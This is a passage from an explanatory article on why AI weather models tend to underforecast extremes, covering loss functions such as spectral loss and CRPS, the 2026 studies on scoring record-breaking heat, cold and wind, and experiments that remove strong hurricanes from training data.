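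Squared error alone is thus not enough to produce weak storms, but the experiment doesn't rule it out as a contributor, because rollout weakens storms by applying squared error to forecasts whose details nobody can predict. The version trained only on ERA5, without rollout, also forecast weak storms from 12 hours onwards, which suggests the training data is a separate cause.

### How a spectral loss keeps storms strong

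A map of winds can be broken down into waves of different lengths, as a chord can be broken down into notes. Long waves describe the jet stream, and short ones describe details such as a hurricane's core. A spectral loss scores these waves instead of individual grid points, which makes it possible to separate errors in the waves' strength from errors in their position.

For waves of size *k*, let $a_k$ be their strength in the forecast and $b_k$ their strength in reality. Let $c_k$ be the correlation between the two sets of waves, which equals 1 if they line up perfectly. Subich and colleagues show that the mean squared error over the whole map is

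$$\text{MSE}=\sum_k\left[(a_k-b_k)^2+2\,a_k b_k(1-c_k)\right].$$

The first part measures errors in strength and the second measures errors in position. The trouble is that the second part also contains $a_k$. If a model can't place the waves correctly, it can still reduce this part of the loss by making them weaker. Subich and colleagues remove that reward with a small change:

$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\left[(a_k-b_k)^2+2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)(1-c_k)\right].$$

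Making the predicted waves weaker than the real ones now makes the first part worse and leaves the second unchanged. For example, a set of waves might have a real strength of 1, and the model might predict their positions with a correlation of only 0.6.

| Strength of the waves in the forecast | Squared error | Spectral loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (blurred) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 (realistic) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

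Squared error is lower for the blurred forecast, and the spectral loss is lower for the realistic one.

Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with the new loss, keeping its design and original weighting of variables. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of this size from scratch. The original model's forecasts of cyclones from the summer of 2022 were too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the ECMWF analyses it was trained on, which are themselves somewhat weak. Both models had the same track errors.

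This is the best evidence that the loss matters, because both models trained on chains of up to 72 hours, yet storms stayed strong in the retrained one. NOAA's version 1.1 also combines a spectral loss with 72-hour chains, though the agency doesn't give the formula for the loss. Both of Subich and colleagues' models produced realistic temperature extremes, so the benefit was mainly to wind.

A spectral loss produces a forecast with a realistic storm, like the sharp forecast in the two-cell example, but the storm may be in the wrong place because the loss can't make its position more predictable. At longer lead times, the retrained GraphCast had more small-scale variation than the real atmosphere. Because squared error favours blurring, a forecasting centre that compared individual forecasts by RMSE alone could wrongly conclude that the spectral loss had made them worse.

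### How ensemble training keeps storms strong

An ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts that together express how likely each outcome is, avoids the choice between a blurred storm and a confident guess. In the two-cell example, half of the forecasts could put the storm in the left cell and half in the right. For this to emerge from training, the loss has to reward a realistic spread. ECMWF trained an ensemble version of AIFS on a loss of this kind, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one grid cell it is

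$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'| ,$$

where *y* is the observed value and *X* and *X′* are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower is better. The first part measures how far the forecasts are from what happened, and the second gives credit for disagreement among them.

The expected CRPS is 15 if every forecast in the ensemble has 25 m/s, and also 15 if every forecast puts the storm in the left cell. If half the forecasts put it in each cell, they miss by 15 on average, but CRPS subtracts 7.5 for their spread, leaving a score of 7.5. CRPS is a proper score, meaning its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

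Scoring each cell separately does not penalize forecasts that put the storm in both cells or in neither. An ensemble in which half the forecasts have 40 m/s in both cells and half have 10 m/s in both would also score 7.5, although the storm can hit only one cell. A loss that also scores the average of the two cells would penalize this ensemble, because the actual average is always 25 and its forecasts average either 40 or 10. ECMWF added a multi-scale loss to its AI ensemble in May 2026.

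Collecting many forecasts from models that blur is not enough. NOAA's hybrid ensemble combines 31 forecasts from its physics-based ensemble with 31 from versions of GraphCast. According to Wang and colleagues, it beats both of its components on all major atmospheric variables, but its hurricane intensity forecasts are worse than those of the physics-based ensemble alone, which is another tail regression.

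Ensemble models can do well on intensity. WeatherNext Cyclones is an AI ensemble trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. According to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, it gave an average of a day or more of extra warning on track, intensity and storm size compared with leading operational models in the 2023 to 2025 seasons. Its success can't be credited to ensemble training alone, because it also learned from records of actual storms.

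Developers can also correct a blurred forecast afterwards. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, built a second model to predict AIFS's intensity errors from the storm's forecast track, its forecast strength and the weather around it. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025. On average, AIFS forecast winds almost 29 knots too weak, and the correction reduced this error to about 2 knots. The AIFS forecasts evidently still contained useful information about how strong a storm would become, even though they blurred the storm itself.

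The gain was largest for storms that strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, which leave people little time to prepare. Maier-Gerber and colleagues gave these cases extra weight in training, and the average error on them fell from about 70 knots to 23. The corrected forecasts still underestimated the peak winds of some of these storms, as did the other leading systems in the comparison.

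## Record-breaking weather and the dispute over how to score it

The best-known study of AI and extreme weather, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that leading AI models beat a physics-based model on average but lost to it on record heat, cold and wind. Between June and October 2026, four more studies re-examined the question using other scores, other reference data and newer models. They support the finding that AI models that produce a single best guess forecast too few records. They also show that AI ensembles forecast the heat records of 2022 better than the leading physics-based ensemble did, so the finding does not hold for AI models in general, at least for heat.

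### A test set made only of records

Studies of extreme weather often count the top 5% of values as extreme, because stronger events are too rare to score. Zhang and colleagues looked for weather more extreme than anything in the models' training data for a given place. For each calendar month at each of the 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits as a record.

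ERA5 contains 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them, and the number of independent weather events is far smaller. Many of the records were also harmless, such as heat records set on unusually mild days in January.

The AI models were GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The baseline was HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had a lower wind RMSE at nearly all of them. But HRES had the smallest errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The same reversal appeared in 2018, in every season and in both the tropics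 and higher latitudes, and when the researchers kept only the most extreme record in each grid cell and month.

The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the size of those that occurred. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in their training data. In their view, AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, a limit that physical equations don't have. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble, since these learn from the same data.

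### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who predicts a record every day will never miss one, and if we score only the days when a record was set, the false alarms don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an honest forecast can score worse than an exaggerated one. If a forecaster must give the same value every day, the mean, $E[Y]$, has the lowest expected squared error over all days. If we score only the days when $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the best value becomes $E[Y\mid Y>t]$, which is higher.

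Even a perfect mean forecast looks too low on days selected in this way. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a place where the record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The best single forecast is 41 °C, which is right on average over many such days but too low on the hot ones.

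| Days that the test keeps | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 41.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 44.3 °C | 3.3 °C |

At the higher thresholds, the shortfall grows almost linearly, even though the forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, a perfect mean forecast is too low on the selected days, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a cap.

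Selection doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. If its forecasts were random draws from the same bell curve, they would still average 41 °C on days that turned out above 43 °C, and their scatter would make their squared error larger than that of the mean forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage. Its forecasts could have contained more information about the coming weather, they could have exaggerated extremes, or the reference data could have favoured them. The later studies contain some evidence for each.

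Zhang, Fischer and colleagues anticipated this objection in their preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), and also tested the models on cases selected by the forecast instead of the outcome. In cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, HRES again had the smaller errors. This check addresses the objection about exaggeration because it counts false alarms against a model, but it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, which makes the sample much smaller. The researchers also plotted how many records each model correctly forecast against how many of its record forecasts came true, and HRES did better on that trade-off too.

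### Misses and false alarms

Zhang later worked with Sebastian Lerch, one of the statisticians who named the forecaster's dilemma, on a study of how much the choice of score matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with operational versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on the record-breaking weather of 2022. All four were scored against the same ECMWF analyses, the estimates of current weather from which the forecasts start.

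HRES again scored best when they evaluated only the records that occurred. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers all days but ignores errors that stay below the record, and HRES scored worst at longer lead times. The counts for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
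|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

HRES did forecast too many heat records, about 50% more than occurred. It forecast roughly the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting cannot explain its lead for those records.

The score that ranked HRES last penalises forecasting a record that doesn't happen more than missing one that does. For the same two-degree error, the penalty is 1 if the forecast is a degree below the record and the outcome a degree above it, but 3 if the forecast is a degree above and the outcome a degree below. Biegert and colleagues warn against treating this ratio as a measure of real-world consequences, because it follows from the mathematics of a score that favours forecasts of the mean.

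For a warning service, as with Finley's tornadoes, the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For every 100 heat records in 2022, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. HRES therefore does less harm if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the break-even ratio is about 2. Missing a deadly heatwave is probably far more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so HRES is the better choice if forecasters take each model's output at face value.

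If records are often broken after Aurora forecasts a degree below the existing record, a forecaster can learn to issue a warning at that point. Biegert and colleagues split each model's score into two parts, one for how well the forecasts separate record days from other days and one for how far they are systematically too high or too low. The first part was similar for all four models, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. Most of the difference between the models was in the second part, which can be reduced by correcting the forecasts afterwards.

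### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers have to choose an estimate, usually ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses. The two often differ on records. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored each model against the data it starts from, ERA5 for the AI models and ECMWF's analyses for HRES.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser, 1.5-degree grid and changed only the reference. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on the records in ERA5.

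| Records and model | Error against ERA5 | Error against ECMWF analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Heat: HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat: GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind: HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind: GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

On heat records, GraphCast is more accurate than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but less accurate when both are scored against the analyses, even though the forecasts and events are the same. The result also reverses for Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and for all three models on cold records. When each model is scored against its own reference, HRES is clearly better, at 0.87 to GraphCast's 1.42.

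HRES's error on these records, 0.87, is lower than its error over all days, 0.96, which is odd for a test on extreme events. The likely reason is that HRES was scored against ECMWF's analyses, in which most of these events were not records. Of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5, only 2,548 were also above the old record in ECMWF's analyses, so HRES often had a less extreme temperature to predict.

The reference data don't explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational AI models using ECMWF's analyses for both, and HRES still did better on record-breaking weather, even though GraphCast's operational version had received extra training on those analyses. The 2022 comparison by Biegert and colleagues confirmed this ranking. But ECMWF produces the analyses with the same physical model as HRES, so using them as the common reference may still favour HRES slightly.

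The check on cases where both models forecast a record is also sensitive to the choice of reference data. In the coarser data for 2020, HRES and the ERA5-trained GraphCast both forecast a heat record 1,716 times. GraphCast's error in these cases was smaller than HRES's when scored against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C) but larger when scored against the analyses (1.09 °C versus 0.90 °C). Zhang and colleagues used the analyses, which may partly explain why HRES had the smaller error in their check.

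For observed wind records, by contrast, HRES had the smallest errors with either reference and at all three lead times that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested. This is the best-supported case of worse performance on extremes, and it is consistent with squared-error training blurring sharp features.

### Scores for probability forecasts

Comparing HRES with GraphCast sets one possible future against an average of many. Ensembles avoid this problem because researchers can score their probabilities on all days, not just record-breaking ones, and still focus on extremes.

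The simplest such score is the Brier score. If a forecast gives a record the probability *p*, then

$$\text{BS}=(p-o)^2,$$

where *o* is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes beyond the record, and for that we need the whole forecast distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and let *y* be the temperature that occurs. The CRPS, which ECMWF used to train its AI ensemble, can also be written as

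$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right]^2dz ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the temperature ends up at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. For any one value of *z*, the squared term is a Brier score for the event "no hotter than *z*". The CRPS adds these up over all temperatures.

Most of those temperatures are ordinary. The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps only the part of the integral above a threshold *t*, such as the old record:

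$$\text{twCRPS}=\int_{t}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right]^2dz .$$

In the example, the forecast has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, which gives an 84% chance of breaking the 40 °C record. Van Velthoven and colleagues consider two outcomes, a record 43 °C and an ordinary 38 °C. The scores are as follows.

| Outcome | Brier score | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
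| 43 °C | 0.03 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 0.71 | 2.44 | 0.60 |

When the temperature reaches 43 °C, the Brier score is nearly perfect because the forecast gave a record a high probability, but the threshold-weighted CRPS is much worse because the forecast gave only a 2% chance of anything so hot. At 38 °C, the threshold-weighted CRPS is still 0.60 because of the probability the forecast placed above the record. It would be the same for any outcome of 40 °C or less, since it gives no weight to temperatures below the threshold.

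That second penalty removes the reward for exaggeration. Shifting the whole curve up by two degrees would improve the score from 1.45 to 0.23 when 43 °C occurred, but worsen it from 0.60 to 2.44 when 38 °C occurred. A test restricted to records would include only the improvement. The threshold-weighted CRPS is a proper score if researchers choose the threshold before they know the outcome.

A good score still doesn't guarantee that a forecast's probabilities can be taken literally. Tail calibration tests this with two conditions. The first is that extremes occur as often as the forecasts predict on average, or $P(Y\ge t)=E[1-F(t)]$. The second concerns how extreme they are. For outcomes above *t*, the quantity

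$$\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one record out of ten, for instance, the temperature should land in the top tenth of what the forecast considered possible above the threshold.

### Turning single values into probabilities

Single-value forecasts can also be scored in this way if a statistical method first turns them into probabilities. In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues did this for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For each grid cell and lead time, they paired a model's forecasts for 2020 with what happened. They then used a fitting procedure to convert each forecast into a probability distribution. The procedure finds the conversion with the best average score, subject only to the constraint that a higher forecast must never lead to lower predicted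 temperatures.

The researchers call the result the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. It measures how much information a forecast gives about extremes once a user has corrected its systematic errors. If GraphCast always forecast record temperatures two degrees too low, the conversion would remove that error.

With ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for all four variables in the study (temperature, wind, air pressure and 24-hour rainfall) at every lead time from one to ten days. The advantage is less consistent in other data. Biegert's group applied the same score to the records of 2022, with ECMWF's analyses as the reference. HRES did best at short lead times, and the AI models beat it only at longer ones, mainly for cold. This suggests that HRES's short-range advantage comes partly from better information.

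The scores are called "potential" because the conversion is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the conversion for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values. This test can't be done for records, because the conversion gives probability only to values in its training data. It therefore always puts the chance of a new record at zero, and every model gets the same score. GraphCast's output may hold useful information about records, but this method can't turn it into a usable forecast of them.

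### AI ensembles and the heat records of 2022

AI ensembles produce their own probabilities, which can be tested directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, using land temperatures in 2022 and forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. It again defines records relative to 1979–2017, but separately for each hour of the day, so unusually warm nights can also count.

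Both AI ensembles had better Brier scores and threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics ensemble at every lead time and threshold, from the hottest 10% of values up to records. Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2 improved CRPS over all temperatures by 25%, so its improvement on records was about as large as its average improvement.

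Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were also hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Some members may still have forecast a new record in these cases, but none forecast a temperature as high as the one observed.

This last comparison includes only records that occurred, so it too can favor forecasts that exaggerate. Weather services routinely correct a raw ensemble with statistics from its past errors, and Wessel and colleagues did this for the physics ensemble using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every member's forecast fell to 9–16%, matching the AI models, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. Its Brier score for records was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's, so the correction closed a bit more than half of the gap to WeatherNext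 2.

The AI ensembles also had the best tail calibration. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics ensemble predicted, 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and about 0.95 times as often as WeatherGen predicted. Both AI ensembles nearly met the condition on how extreme the records were.

On July 19, 2022, during the heatwave that brought the United Kingdom its first 40 °C reading, London was hotter than any member of the physics ensemble had predicted in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast too much heat and corrected this as the day approached, while the physics ensemble was too cool throughout.

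Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the earlier result to comparing a single physical forecast with an average. They note that HRES was warmer than the mean of the physics ensemble in more than 80% of record-breaking cases, because a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean. That can't fully explain the figure, since a random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be warmer than the mean only about half the time, even on days that ended in a record. HRES must also have had a warm bias, had more information about the outcome or benefited from the reference data.

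The choice of reference also affects how ensembles rank. ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses share only 317,268 heat records for 2022, about half of those in ERA5 and 40% of those in the analyses. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost their consistent lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records in some forecasts valid at midnight UTC. Both AI models had been trained to match the analyses. An earlier version of WeatherGen, trained on ERA5 alone, clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all the models when scored against the analyses.

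Testing against weather stations is more independent because it does not rely on either gridded data set. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, when it is daytime over most land. WeatherGen's gains were 7% and 16%. These results favour the AI ensembles, but local records are still hard to forecast. Half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble.

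### Records broken by a wide margin

If AI models' forecasts were capped near the old record, AI ensembles should lose their advantage as records get more extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on the land weather of 2022 with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen. They started with the records from 1979–2021 and raised the threshold in steps. Each step was a fraction of the local standard deviation of monthly extremes, so that places with steady climates could be compared with places with variable ones.

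For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the four ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvements were 2–10% and 26–46%. For cold, the AI models mostly kept their lead, but it didn't grow consistently.

The results for wind are much less favourable to the AI ensembles. Two days ahead, three of the four were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen was the only AI ensemble that outperformed it throughout.

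Average scores would have been a poor guide to these rankings. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a CRPS almost 20% worse than the physics ensemble's over all winds two days ahead, but they did better on record winds.

Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's large improvement for heat at the old record came from days when no record fell. On days when one did, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and for records at least two standard deviations deep it was 18% worse. WeatherNext 2 did better overall because the physics ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many of these deep records as occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a different one from recognizing a catastrophic heatwave in advance. The cold results are stronger in this respect, since all four AI ensembles also improved on the deep cold records that occurred.

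Wessel and colleagues found that the same physics ensemble predicted too few heat records, but they used a finer grid and ECMWF's analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues took both the thresholds and the outcomes from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of the physics ensemble, and they suggest that this mismatch may explain part of the AI models' growing lead. When they scored against the analyses instead, the three AI models trained on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble at the old heat record but mostly did better further beyond it. The results for the most extreme heat rest on only 28 combinations of grid cell and time that were two standard deviations beyond the record, and some of these probably belong to the same heatwaves.

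### How much of the original finding holds

Single-value AI forecasts predict too few records, and they are too mild when records are broken. A forecaster who replaced HRES with GraphCast or Aurora and read the output literally would miss more records. That is a tail regression for any user who cares more about misses than false alarms. The evidence is strongest for wind. For temperature, the size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on the reference data, and a forecaster who knows the model's typical errors can identify some of the records that its raw output misses.

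The claim that AI models can't forecast beyond their training data has much weaker support. Even a perfect mean forecast would have larger errors on bigger records, and AI ensembles trained on much the same history forecast record heat well. That success doesn't prove the ensembles can extrapolate, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be routine in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. A stricter test is to withhold a whole class of events from training, as researchers have done with strong hurricanes.

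The evidence for AI ensembles also comes from a single year. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, and the physics ensemble they used now has a finer grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues included wind, but only over land, twice a day, and on grid cells about 165 km wide at the equator, so their data can't show gusts or brief local peaks.

Forecasts of record rainfall are largely untested. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases and depends heavily on resolution. The June study included it and ranked GraphCast first, but it used the same ERA5 data and converted the forecasts to probabilities before ranking them. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, and suggest that the model may have learned from similar storms in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*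 examines the Dubai event.

None of the record studies tests hurricane intensity. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in its small core, mostly over the sea, so a coarse grid of land cells can't capture them. The success of AI ensembles on heat is therefore not evidence against the intensity errors that NOAA reported for AIGFS. Air temperature varies smoothly over large areas and produces hundreds of thousands of record values a year, so temperature extremes are among the easier ones to forecast and score.

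## Storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model can also fail on an extreme event because its training data contains no similar events. This problem is separate from blurring, which makes even familiar kinds of storm weaker in the predicted weather and can be reduced with a better loss function. If the data contains no Category 5 hurricanes, developers can't fix the gap by giving them more weight in training, because there are no examples to weight.

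Climate scientists use the term gray swan for an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. For an AI model, the relevant record is its training data, so the 2022 heat records that AI ensembles forecast well may not have been gray swans. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by removing strong storms from a model's training data. The retrained model forecast global weather as well as the original, but it predicted that Category 5 storms would weaken when they were growing stronger.

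### Five training sets for one model

Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that forecasts in six-hour steps, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They treated any sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics as a strong storm, roughly Category 3 to 5. The model learns from snapshots of the whole globe, so removing a storm meant removing the entire snapshot.

| Training set | Share of data removed | Strong tropical storms left in |
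|---|---|---|
| All data | None | All |
| Random cut | 25% | All |
| No strong storms | 25% | None |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | About 13% | Those in other basins |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | About 2% | Those in other basins |

The random cut is the experiment's control. A model trained without strong storms also loses a quarter of its data, most of it ordinary weather, and that alone might make its forecasts worse. The random cut removes just as many snapshots, with the same spread over the seasons, but keeps every strong storm. If a model trained on the remaining data still forecasts well, the smaller amount of data can't explain any worse forecasts from the model trained without strong storms.

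Sun and colleagues trained five models on each of the five training sets to allow for chance differences between training runs. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they counted as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. Each model forecast each storm from two stages in its growth, with 51 slightly different starting conditions at each stage. This gave 5,100 forecasts per training set at each stage.

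### The failure that average scores missed

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. The models trained on all data and on the random cut forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached Category 5 pressure. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

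The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before a storm crossed the 988-hectopascal threshold, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then almost stop strengthening. When the forecast started a day after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the strengths in their training data. A forecaster could not have told from the output that the forecast was wrong.

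The random cut raises the share of snapshots with strong storms from a quarter to a third, which could hide a small effect of having less data. But less data would not explain why the other models' storms stop strengthening so close to the threshold the researchers chose.

Average scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained on all data, on the random cut and without strong storms had similar RMSE, both globally and in the tropics. They also forecast the tracks of the Category 5 storms and the intensity of Category 1 and 2 storms about equally well. A separate score for hurricane intensity could also fail to reveal the problem, because only about a quarter of tropical cyclones reach Category 3.

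The average score stayed the same instead of improving, so this is not quite a tail regression. The experiment is still unusually informative, because when two weather centres' models differ on extremes, the cause could be their design, loss or data. Here the design, training procedure and amount of data were the same, so the missing storms must explain the difference.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

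The training data without strong tropical storms still included plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. These didn't help the models, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. A mid-latitude storm grows from the contrast between warm and cold air. Very low pressure in the tropics nearly always comes with strong wind, but in the middle latitudes it often comes with light wind.

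Training on strong storms from another tropical basin did help. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 test storms in that basin, and for three of them they did about as well as the models trained on all data. The models trained without strong Atlantic storms also recovered part of the skill in the Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these models did worse than the full version because their training data contained fewer strong storms overall. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the removed data, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounts for only 9%. Training on local storms may therefore matter as well. The Atlantic evidence is thin, however, because only four of the 20 test storms listed in the paper's *Supporting Information* were there. One of the 20 never happened and appears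 only in ERA5, because of an error in the physics-based model used to produce that dataset.

The researchers call this kind of learning translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain the forecasts of Dubai's extreme rain in April 2024. Around the city, 60 mm fell in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead. Its training data included many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers did not retrain GraphCast without those storms because of the cost, so translocation is a likely explanation but has not been demonstrated.

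The same study shows that a forecast can be too weak even when the training data included similar events. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Since the training data was the same for both forecasts, blurring probably caused the low five-day forecast. GraphCast also predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm for five mid-latitude storms that each brought 90 mm or more, although it had trained on similar storms with up to 126 mm.

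### Newer models and other hazards

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only this one. They also tested a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, and a model that fails that test might still forecast a storm slightly stronger than any in its training data.

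Newer AI ensembles still underestimate cyclone winds, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* suggests that ERA5, their original training data, is partly responsible. Even after extra training on ECMWF's analyses, two of them produced storms about as strong as those in ERA5. All the models in that comparison had trained on strong storms, so it can't show how they would handle a storm stronger than any they had trained on.

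A much simpler experiment had the same result as the hurricane study. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 test on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part left out of its training.

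River floods gave a different result. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on US rivers using only years without a flood bigger than the river would reach about once in five years, then tested it on years with such floods. They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The network's median score was 0.81, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for two traditional models.

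Several differences could explain this. The network received the actual rainfall as input, so it only had to estimate how much water would reach the river. The researchers also set the threshold separately for each river but trained the network on all the rivers together, so a flood that was new to one river could resemble flows in another, which leaves room for translocation. And a once-in-five-years flood is a fairly low threshold. *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network did slightly worse than one of the two traditional models on the most extreme floods.

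Baste and colleagues also found that a similar network they trained on Swiss rivers could never predict a flow above 73 mm of water a day, although its training data included a flow of 183 mm. The limit comes from the network's internal formulas and the values it learns in training. A larger network or more varied data can raise the limit, but neither guarantees realistic forecasts of extremes.

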